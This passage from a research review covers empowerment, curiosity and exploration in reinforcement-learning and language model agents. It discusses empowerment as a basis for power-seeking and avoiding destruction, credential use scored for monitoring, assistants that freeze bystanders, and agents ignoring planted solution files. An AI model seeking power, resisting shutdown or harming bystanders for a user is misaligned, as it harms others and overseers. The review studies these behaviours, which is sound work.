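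Empowerment also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. On an open grid, an agent can reach 13 squares in two steps, which gives 3.70 bits, and 61 squares in five steps, which gives 5.93. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box the agent couldn't move, the box blocked some routes and lowered five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A pushable box raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also choose where the box ended up. If the agent couldn't see the pushable box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box.

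The last result follows from the original definition, which counts only influence that the agent can perceive. Under the same definition, an agent that can open any of eight different files has 3 bits of empowerment even if it can't edit them, because its choice determines what it sees next. Empowerment in this sense doesn't distinguish an agent that can change a company's records from one that can only choose which records to read.

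### Control compared with information

The unreliable switch and the first flip of the biased coin both give 0.53 bits by the same arithmetic, but the information is about different things. The first flip gives information about which side the coin favours, and later flips give less and less. The lamp gives information about the agent's own choice, and still gives 0.53 bits on the hundredth press, long after the agent has learned how often the switch fails.

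A fully known room can therefore offer high empowerment and no information gain. If the agent can step to any of five squares, it has 2.32 bits of empowerment at every step, even if it has nothing left to learn about the room. The agent may learn a great deal from a film that it cannot pause or change, but it has no empowerment while watching. It has none while watching television static either, and it gains no information from the static.

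*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the measure as a complement to curiosity. It isn't designed to make an agent explore, and an agent with high empowerment has no reason to investigate the rest of its environment. The paper also treats zero empowerment as equivalent to death, since nothing the agent does then makes any difference that it can perceive. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore tries to avoid destruction even if nobody told it to survive, which is why empowerment comes up in arguments about power-seeking.

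### Estimating empowerment from text

A language model agent's environment is hard to reduce to a list of states and results. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method that works from records of what agents observed and did. They estimate effective empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually behaves and not on the best possible way of choosing actions:

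*E*(π) = average of log₂ [*P*(*s*⁎ | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*s*⁎ | *s*)]

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action the agent takes under its policy π, and *s*⁎ is a state some random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. Suppose a page listing every customer's orders is four times as likely to appear after the agent types a certain password as after its usual mix of actions in that state. A session in which the agent types the password and later sees the page then contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits, to the average.

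Effective empowerment depends on what an agent actually does. An agent that always steps left from a certain square has none there, even if it could have stepped to four other squares. The measure therefore needs records in which the agent does different things in the same state. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals to produce this variety, but did not give the goals to the estimator.

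The method first splits each record into triples of an observation, the action that followed, and a later observation from the same session. A pretrained text model with a small trainable network on top then turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Simple counting would fail here because it would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states, though they describe the same one.

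Next, the researchers use contrastive training to fit two scoring functions. The first receives an observation and an action, and is trained to pick out the true later observation from others drawn from different sessions. The second is trained to do the same without the action. After enough training, each score approximates the logarithm of how much more likely a later observation is, given what the function received, than it is in general. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves the part that depends on the action, which is the logarithm in the formula. The estimate is the average of this difference over all triples. Because training is imperfect, some estimates are negative, although true empowerment cannot be.

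Song and colleagues checked the method on text versions of a small grid with boxes and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. In both, they could also calculate effective empowerment directly from the underlying states. The method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with these values, where 1 means identical order. When another language model reworded the grid's descriptions, direct counting was typically off by 0.30 bits and the new method by 0.05. The method handled rewording less well in the Tower of Hanoi. In one comparison, its average estimate was about 0.03 bits when the true average was about 0.30.

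### Results on websites and customer service

Song and colleagues expected effective empowerment to track general ability, because an agent that can steer towards many different states should do well on many different goals. They tested this with four older models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of websites. In three of its four domains, models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, they found no clear relationship. They suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

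Over all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, but this was still higher than for simpler measures, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, none of which exceeded 0.16. Qwen2.5-32B was an outlier, with fairly high empowerment but poor performance on the Reddit tasks. In about 40% of its Reddit sessions, it left the test site for external websites, often the real Reddit. This took it to many new pages but didn't help it finish its task.

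Measured empowerment can also be high when an agent has no useful control, as happened on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On airline tasks, three versions of Qwen2.5 ranked in the same order on empowerment and reward. On retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, the smaller versions had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands, which affected what they saw next by producing many different error messages.

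The method can also score single actions. In the two games, legal moves scored much higher than illegal ones, which changed nothing. On the web, Song and colleagues required agents to log in to a shop's administration pages before starting their tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 sessions. Logging in earned no reward by itself, but typing a correct username or password scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for incorrect attempts. Scores like these could help developers monitor agents without listing every sensitive action in advance.

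Correct usernames had the highest score per action, at 0.45 bits, ahead of correct passwords at 0.21. This is odd, because a username gives no access without its password. One possible explanation is that an agent that types the right username has found the login details and will probably enter the password next. The score depends on what usually follows an action, so an action can score highly because of what it reveals about the agent.

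None of these scores shows that an agent wants influence. The agents needed to log in to do their tasks, and their instructions said where to find the passwords. Song and colleagues write that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent seeks power. An agent with an administrator's password can do a great deal, whether it tends to seek such access or its user simply gave it the password. To test for a drive, a researcher could offer an agent two ways of finishing the same task, with the slightly slower way leaving it with more access. An agent that kept choosing the slower way, even when no further work was coming, would be giving up speed for control.

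### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Studying how people explore can help show which of these measures goes with good exploration. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared 26 children aged eight or older, 24 adults and several artificial agents in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. The researchers showed the human players the controls, gave them no goal or score, and let them play for up to 20 minutes. Two kinds of agent received only intrinsic rewards, one for novelty and the other for visiting varied states. A third received rewards for the game's achievements, such as making a new tool.

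Adults explored best, outperforming both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on every measure. The artificial agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar results. People who unlocked more achievements also visited a greater variety of states and had higher empowerment, but not higher information gain. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may be the better guide early on, and that control may be better once most kinds of state are familiar.

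This is weak evidence that people seek empowerment. The researchers calculated empowerment from what each player had already tried, treating untried actions as giving no control, and summed it over all states. A player who discovers more things that work will therefore tend to score higher, whatever the motive. The researchers also didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, so the study can't show whether such an agent would explore well. The poor result for information gain should also be read cautiously, because the formula counted how often a player had tried each action in each state, and so would credit repeated flips of a fair coin even though they teach the player nothing.

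The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Among ten children who talked enough for analysis, those who stated goals more often, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Asking questions had no such relationship. Ten children are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that choosing a goal may help exploration more than expressing curiosity does.

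### Curiosity and control near lava

Researchers can use simulations to test what the Crafter study could not, because they can give otherwise identical agents different drives. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) placed agents in a grid with walls, slippery ice, and lava that ended the attempt if an agent fell in. Each agent started in a corner room and had to pass through a narrow gap beside the lava to reach the rest of the grid.

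Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it often died because it kept testing the ice and slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, but it barely moved from where it started. Gruaz and colleagues' empowerment-seeking agents had the same weakness, because unfamiliar places seemed to offer them little control.

An agent that maximised the sum of information gain and empowerment discovered most of the grid and had the best ratio of discoveries to deaths. This makes sense because information gain draws an agent towards places it doesn't understand and fades as it learns them. Empowerment then keeps it away from the ones it can't control. But the combined agent was unsafe at first because it still had to learn which places were dangerous. Dying did it little harm, since it got a new attempt after each death.

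The advantage was smaller for agents that had to learn from images how to represent their surroundings. Mantiuk and colleagues trained these agents without a task in four more kinds of grid, then tested how well they could reach goals in similar grids. Agents trained on novelty or information gain did better where events were predictable, and those trained on empowerment did better where walls or obstacles moved at random. In the predictable grids, empowerment-seeking agents settled in open areas away from obstacles. In the random ones, they kept moving because standing still did not preserve control. Agents that sought information gain often got stuck watching the random movements. They relied on a learned estimate of information gain, which did not reliably separate noise from things they could learn, although information gain itself excludes noise in theory.

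### Empowering a person

An assistant can also maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. It doesn't need to know what the person wants, because someone with more options is usually better placed to reach any goal. Early assistants of this kind worked in simple grids and video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types.

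The researchers assume that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence over the result, since almost anyone would type the same thing. The assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To find these points, the researchers took programs people had written and used a language model to calculate the probability of each continuation. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4, the running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.37. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

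In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions. People accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted less of what they accepted. In tests where another language model played the programmer, the assistant nearly tripled the success rate on difficult problems compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

These results support stopping at decision points, but Ellis and colleagues used predictability as a stand-in for empowerment and did not measure how many options the programmers had. Code can be predictable even when the programmer has other options. For example, if programmers often make the same security mistake, the mistake is predictable, and an assistant trained this way may write it for them without pausing.

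### What happens to everyone else

The suggestions in that study affected only the programmers, but many assistants work in places that people share. An assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager gives the manager more options and leaves colleagues with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using grids that contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind was rewarded for helping or harming the bystander. The researchers then measured the bystander's empowerment with each trained assistant and with one that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with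 the random one.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander directly, for example by standing on the square it was trying to reach. Others just failed to help. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it would not benefit the user. This counts as a loss only because the baseline was an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. The percentages would probably be different if the baseline had been no assistant at all.

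Assistants that maximised empowerment did less harm than those that inferred goals, and the difference was large for the most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so an assistant maximising empowerment had less reason to stop the bystander.

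The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers found no obvious way to choose better weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each can do, which is seldom realistic in an office or on a shared computer system.

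## How language model agents explore when a task calls for it

Unlike the programs in these simulations, a deployed language model agent usually receives no reward for exploring. But even an agent with no curiosity has a reason to explore when a task is hard to do well otherwise. Researchers have tested language models on many such tasks, and most explored less than the tasks required.

### The two-armed bandit

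The simplest of these tasks is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, the agent pulls one of two levers and sees whether it pays. Suppose lever A pays 60% of the time and lever B 50%, but the agent knows neither figure. It exploits when it pulls the lever with the better record, and explores when it pulls the other one to learn more about it. That information is more valuable when more rounds are left, because the agent can use it only in later rounds.

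An agent that never explores can easily get stuck. Suppose lever A wins 60% of the time and lever B wins 50%, and the agent tries each once, then always pulls the one with the better average. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that A loses and B wins on the first tries. The agent then never pulls A again, because A's average is zero and B's stays above zero however often B loses later. Over 50 rounds, it wins about five fewer times than it would by always pulling A.

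A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound algorithm. It pulls the lever with the highest value of

*x̄* + *c* √(ln *t* / *n*)

where *x̄* is the lever's average payoff so far, *n* is the number of times the agent has pulled it, *t* is the number of rounds played, and *c* sets the weight of the bonus. Like a novelty bonus, the second term shrinks with each pull. It also grows slowly for a neglected lever, so the agent eventually returns to it. The bonus is there only to find the lever that pays more, which makes this exploration instrumental.

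### Settling too early

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit task with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button early in more than 60% of runs and never returned to it, although each run lasted 500 rounds. Other combinations of model and prompt kept choosing all the buttons about equally often. The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results, and an instruction to reason step by step, and it failed when the summary was removed.

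*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) found that models of that period also explored better when the prompt told them to find out which option was best than when it told them to choose the best one.

The 2024 result probably reflects, in part, models' difficulty in reading a long list of outcomes. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) removed the need to explore. They gave models a record of every button's payoffs and asked which button had the best payoffs. GPT-4 did poorly on this, while GPT-5-mini was always right. Harris and Slivkins also found that models can help when there are too many options to try, such as all the possible titles for a scientific paper. The model suggests a short list of candidates, which an ordinary bandit algorithm can then test.

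Newer models still distribute their effort badly in other tasks. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple programs consistently beat language models at several search tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, it often settled on a nearby peak and used most of its remaining queries near that peak.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) tested how well five models could find the best candidate using a fixed number of noisy laboratory measurements, simulated partly from real protein data. Three models spent most of their measurements re-testing candidates they had already tried. On artificial data, another model made the opposite mistake of trusting single readings, and all five chose worse candidates than a basic scripted strategy did. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing and helped two of the models choose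 much better on the protein data. Those two had apparently run short of new candidates worth testing, which can look like a lack of interest in anything new.

### Choosing among other agents

An agent that delegates work also faces a bandit problem, because it has to find out which other agents are reliable. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass each arithmetic question to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. In every round, the model saw how often it had used each agent and how well each had done, so it did not have to keep count.

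In 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose the better agent either almost always or almost never. The upper confidence bound algorithm tried both agents and usually moved towards the better one. The agents differed so little that even a good method could sometimes pick the wrong one, but the models settled on one within the first few rounds, long before they had enough evidence to tell which was better. Difficulty reading the record is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's failure, because the record was already a summary.

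The same habit appeared when four different models worked on difficult science questions and could consult one another. Even with a prompt to balance exploration and exploitation, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. In another experiment, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held one passage, and only two passages were relevant to the question. The copies holding the relevant passages changed from question to question. Letting the models choose whom to ask worked worse than choosing at random.

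Choi et al. improved the results by having a separate algorithm choose among the agent's colleagues. The algorithm estimates how useful each colleague will be from features such as its past success and how much its answer differs from the agent's, then adds a bonus for uncertainty. Because the exploration comes from the algorithm, the improvement isn't evidence that the models themselves became more inclined to explore.

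### People and models in Little Alchemy 2

In the computer game *Little Alchemy 2*, unlike in a bandit task, the options have meanings that can help an agent guess which is best. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, such as steam. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared the records of 29,493 people with those of five models that each had 500 attempts.

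| Player | Elements discovered in 500 attempts (average) |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

The two models that beat people, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. To explain the differences, the researchers estimated how much each player's choices depended on uncertainty and on empowerment. An element's uncertainty was high if the player had seldom used it. Its empowerment was an estimate of how many further elements it could lead to, a simpler measure than channel capacity, the usual meaning of the term. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Most models' choices depended hardly at all on empowerment, while o1's depended on it more than people's did. o1 also seldom repeated combinations it had already tried.

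Longer reasoning may have made this possible. DeepSeek-R1 reviewed past attempts and predicted results at much greater length than GPT-4o before each choice. Pan and colleagues also found a strong signal for uncertainty in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 70B and a weaker one for empowerment in layer 72. They concluded that such models decide before processing empowerment. The evidence for this is mixed, because disabling the empowerment signal made the model's choices depend less on empowerment, so even this late signal influenced them. Greater knowledge could also explain part of o1's lead, since a model that knows what things are made of needs fewer failed attempts.

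The players' goal was to discover as many elements as possible, and elements with high empowerment help them do that. An agent that explores well as a means to that goal would therefore prefer these elements, as o1 did.

### Splitting the lost reward

A low score can mean that an agent discovered too little or that it made poor use of what it discovered. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate these losses:

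*R*\* − *R* = (*R*\* − *R*ₖ) + (*R*ₖ − *R*)

Here *R*\* is the best possible score, *R* is the agent's score, and *R*ₖ is the best score a perfect planner could reach using only what the agent has seen. The first bracket is the exploration gap and the second is the exploitation gap.

Suppose the best route through a maze is worth 15 points, and an agent takes the best route it knows, worth 9. It loses 6 points, all from too little exploration. On the next attempt, it tries an unfamiliar path and collects only 3 points, but discovers a route worth 12. Its total loss doubles to 12 points, but only 3 of those now come from too little exploration, because the best route it knows is 3 points short of the best possible. It gave up the other 9 points, the difference between the 12-point route and the 3 points it collected, in order to explore.

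Grams and colleagues told models to gather information about rewards scattered through grids of rooms. The table shows each model's losses on its last attempt as a share of the best possible score.

| Agent | Total loss | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Share of the grid seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 33% | 7% | 26% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 29% | 9% | 58% |
| o1-mini | 43% | 6% | 38% | 88% |
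| GPT-4o | 44% | 30% | 14% | 54% |
| Random movement | 85% | 32% | 53% | 69% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than o1-mini but explored much less, covering less of the grid than even random movement did. Models that did better on a general test of knowledge and reasoning tended to have smaller exploration gaps. The instructions asked for exploration, so o1-mini's exploitation gap may be large partly because it followed them more closely.

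### Planted solutions

In all these tasks, the agent knows what it is looking for. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) studies what agents do when they come across something useful that they did not expect. It defines environmental curiosity as the capability to recognise and investigate such observations. To measure it, the researchers planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs), the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's folder. In AppWorld (everyday jobs such as sending messages), it was an extra command, described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

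The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Command A Reasoning that they had trained further on terminal tasks. They counted a solution as found when it appeared in the agent's context, and as used when the agent ran a command that mentioned it.

| Benchmark | Runs in which agents found the solution | Runs in which they used it | Success of gpt-oss-120b without and with a planted solution |
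|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% | 40.5%, 43.1% |

The usage figures are percentages of all runs, including those in which the solution never appeared. In the Terminal-Bench runs where it did appear, gpt-oss-120b used it about 46% of the time and the other two models about 63%. Even these rates are low, because the prompt for this benchmark told the agents to investigate every file they discovered. On the other two benchmarks, agents ignored nearly everything they found.

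Engländer and colleagues identify three main influences on these rates:

- **Tools.** Adding a file-editing tool to the basic command line reduced gpt-oss-120b's use of solutions on SWE-Bench from 17% to 11% of runs in one agent program and from 16% to 8% in another. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing.
- **Reasoning.** Moving gpt-oss-120b from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its use of solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero.
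- **Training data.** A model trained on AppWorld tasks used the planted command at least once in ten attempts on 27% of AppWorld tasks. A model trained on a broader set of terminal tasks did so on 41%.

The prompt also made a difference. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used planted solutions in 23% of runs with a basic prompt and in 37% when the prompt told it to investigate every file. The second prompt also gave the best success rate on the original tasks. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the setups with the most environmental curiosity perform best, but their results do not fully support this. The editing tool and the narrow AppWorld training both raised success on a single attempt while reducing the use of planted solutions.

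### Whether agents avoid the solutions as cheating

An agent might leave a ready-made solution unused because using it looks like cheating, a form of restraint that developers would often want. Engländer and colleagues tested a related explanation, that agents suspect a trap. They used GLM-4.7 to sort runs in which an agent found a solution but did not use it into five categories, based on the agent's reasoning. This turned up no runs in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which its reasoning stated a preference for its own approach. In almost all the others, the agent either did not mention the solution or mentioned it and moved on.

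This does not rule out the cheating explanation. None of the five categories covered it, and GLM-4.7 was given only the three turns after each discovery. A model trained to leave answer keys alone might also do so without writing down a reason. More reasoning led to more use, which the researchers take as evidence against deliberate avoidance. But more reasoning could also help an agent work out that the file is there for it to use.

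Renaming the solution file is a better test of whether agents avoid it because it looks like an answer key. When the researchers changed the name of the Terminal-Bench solution from "solution.sh" to "README.md", an ordinary name for a file of instructions, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost the same as before. If the agent had been avoiding an apparent answer key, it should have opened the README more often. When the agent discovered the solution, a reminder to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised its use of the solution from 37% to 53%. Both results suggest inattention explains much of the gap on Terminal-Bench.

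In AppWorld, by contrast, the planted command openly offered the complete answer, and agents almost never used it. The researchers did not test a version with a less suspicious description, so the cheating explanation is hardest to rule out in AppWorld, which also has the widest gap. A simple test would be to tell agents that they may use anything they find, without mentioning the command. If they then used it much more often, many had probably been holding back rather than failing to notice it.

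### Sampling compared with investigation

Making a model's output more random has done little to help agents that search too narrowly. When Engländer and colleagues varied the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, agents' use of planted solutions barely changed. In *Little Alchemy 2*, higher temperatures made models repeat fewer old combinations, but most of the new ones produced nothing.

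Amayuelas and colleagues argue that varied output differs from directed investigation, in which an agent chooses its actions for what it can learn from them. They compare two agents that study a new material. The first generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. The second uses competing hypotheses to predict the result of each possible experiment, then runs the one it expects to learn the most from.

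An agent looking for a bug in one of eight files can find it in three tests if each test rules out half of the remaining files. An agent that opens files at random, without tracking which ones it has checked, needs eight tries on average.

A language model can learn during a session, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may count as learning from the environment, but they argue that the agent still chooses actions based on its task rather than on what it expects to learn, and that it loses what it learned when the observations leave its context. They think changing the prompt or sampling method can't fix either problem.

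This argument is overstated. It describes how developers build most agents today better than it describes what language models can do. The paper that makes it cites WorldLLM, a system in which a language model with unchanged weights writes and revises hypotheses about its environment. The system chooses actions according to how well those hypotheses predict the results. A prompt that asks for the most informative test, together with a file for notes, could produce some of the same behavior.

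### Exploring before acting

Agents can also explore before they receive a task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure this exploration with exploration checkpoint coverage. For each environment, they list checkpoints that a competent explorer should discover, such as the rooms in a house, the important objects and what the agent can do with them. Coverage is the share of checkpoints that the agent reaches or observes, so an agent that discovers 12 out of 40 has a coverage of 30%.

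The researchers put models into a simulated household, a science laboratory and a crafting game, with no task except to explore freely for up to 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89.5% coverage, GPT-4.1 49.3% and the small model Qwen3-4B 28.5%. Reinforcement learning on tasks alone reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage to 18.8%. The same training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's coverage from 22.2% to 12.6%, and that model stopped exploring after about 9 steps instead of 50.

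Ye and colleagues then rewarded coverage directly. In an exploration round, the model explores the same environment several times, and each attempt receives the score

*A*ᵢ = (*C*ᵢ − average coverage) / standard deviation of coverage

where *C*ᵢ is the attempt's coverage. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. The researchers alternated this with ordinary task training, using five task attempts for every exploration attempt. In use, the agent explores, writes a summary of what it found, and receives that summary along with its task. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rate over the three environments.

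| Training | Straight to the task | Exploration first |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Models without exploration training did slightly worse when they explored before attempting the task, because their summaries added little except distraction. The extra steps alone therefore do not explain the gain from combined training. Good summaries also helped when they came from another model. Summaries from Claude Opus 4.5 raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points.

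Training on exploration also helped agents that went straight to the task. On tasks they failed, agents with task training alone repeated 63% of their actions and never recovered from an error. Agents with both kinds of training repeated 25% and recovered from 20% of errors.

### What task performance reveals about drives

A strong general drive for novelty or information should be easiest to see in a model when exploring also helps with the task, because curiosity and the task then lead to the same actions. Failure to explore in these conditions is evidence against such a drive. Suppose that in Choi and colleagues' experiment one agent has answered 20 of 40 questions correctly and the other has failed its only question. Judging by these averages, trying the second agent again means giving up half a correct answer. A model that never does so values learning about an almost untested agent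 at less than half a correct answer, even though the information could also improve its later choices.

These failures are weaker evidence against narrower drives. A model with no drive to learn which of two colleagues is better at arithmetic might still open unfamiliar folders. The experiment might also have failed to detect a drive because the model misread the record, ran out of candidates or treated a planted solution as off limits.

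However, success on these tasks is not evidence of a drive to explore. The upper confidence bound algorithm explores bandit problems well using a single formula designed only to maximize reward. Claude Opus 4.5 covered most of its environments after researchers told it to explore. The reasoning models' better results in *Little Alchemy 2* would be expected if they had only become better at judging which attempts were worth making. Exploration that continued after it stopped improving the results would be more informative. The 2024 models that kept pressing all five buttons at equal rates did something like this, but a model that could not tell which button was best would do the same.

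## What language model agents do without a task

When an agent has no task, its exploration serves no assigned goal, so its behaviour can reveal more about its drives. This setup, called the open-ended condition, resembles the unsupervised break in Deci's puzzle experiment. Experiments with agents in this condition have had very different results. In one, agents spent 30 hours building towers and inventing sports, while in another, most agents read the same files repeatedly and produced nothing.

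### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents on separate copies of a small simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It received text descriptions of everything on the island and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire. There was no score. Every hour, a program restored the island to its original state and started a new session. The agent kept only the files it had written, including one memory file for events and one for knowledge and techniques.

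Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, and four built towers at least ten blocks high. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled with the rock. Agent 12 never climbed anything and spent 25 sessions in a row laying out figures on the ground, including a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat. Some agents also did nothing for long periods. After building a spiral galaxy out of cubes, Agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and answered each of the next automatic prompts with a single full stop.

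All 13 agents started from the same state with the same files. Their histories may have diverged so much because each agent read its own notes at the start of every session, so a chance difference in the first hours could affect every later session.

### Signs of play

Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with classic accounts of play and found four signatures of play. One was making up unnecessary rules, as when Agent 1 placed eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another was returning to finished activities in new forms. Agent 1's game of throw-and-catch, for example, developed over many sessions into juggling several objects. A third was make-believe. Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, when the real time reached 16:00, stood at four o'clock as the hour hand.

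The fourth signature is pursuing goals for their own sake without becoming too attached to them. The researchers' main example is Agent 10's juggling record. Its program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, but a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come back down. The agent worked out that the program had been grabbing each block just after releasing it. It cancelled the record, corrected the timing and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. The agent behaved as if it cared about more than reporting a success. But a good coding assistant also checks suspicious results at work, so the episode is weak evidence of play.

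A language model searched the records for episodes with at least one signature and found 682 in 23 runs, ten of which used other models.

| Model | Runs | Episodes | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 495 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 112 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 75 | 15 |

None of the 23 agents had a task, so the search can't show how many such episodes the same judge would find in ordinary assigned work. In a separate ten-hour comparison of Claude models, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each signature. The scores were sums over episodes, so a model would also score higher just by doing more.

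### What the agents learned

The researchers then gave each experienced agent four goals, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 copies whose memory files were blank.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
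| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Both groups used the same model weights, so the difference had to come from the memory files. The researchers confirmed this by deleting parts of the files. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this method from Agent 2's files, it built an average of two towers instead of six. Its scores on the other goals did not change.

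One technique was new even to the island's designers. A block thrown straight up from the ground cannot reach the top of the Spire, but six agents discovered that a block thrown during a jump goes much higher. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had written this part of the simulator and had added a rule that nobody asked for:

*v* = *s* *d* + 6*u* + 0.35*w*

Here *v* is the block's velocity, *s* the speed of the throw, *d* its direction, *u* a unit vector pointing straight up, and *w* the velocity of the agent's body. Codex added the last term.

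Agent 1 found the effect through an experiment. It knew that a standing throw reached a height of about 19.6. It expected a throw during a jump to reach about 26, but the block rose to 32.2. It suggested that the block had inherited the agent's upward speed, and predicted that a throw on the way down would not go as high. That block peaked at 16.3, lower than the standing throw, even though it was released from higher up. The agent chose this test because the result would distinguish between explanations, which is the directed investigation that Amayuelas and colleagues find missing in current agents. The researchers selected this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often agents work this way.

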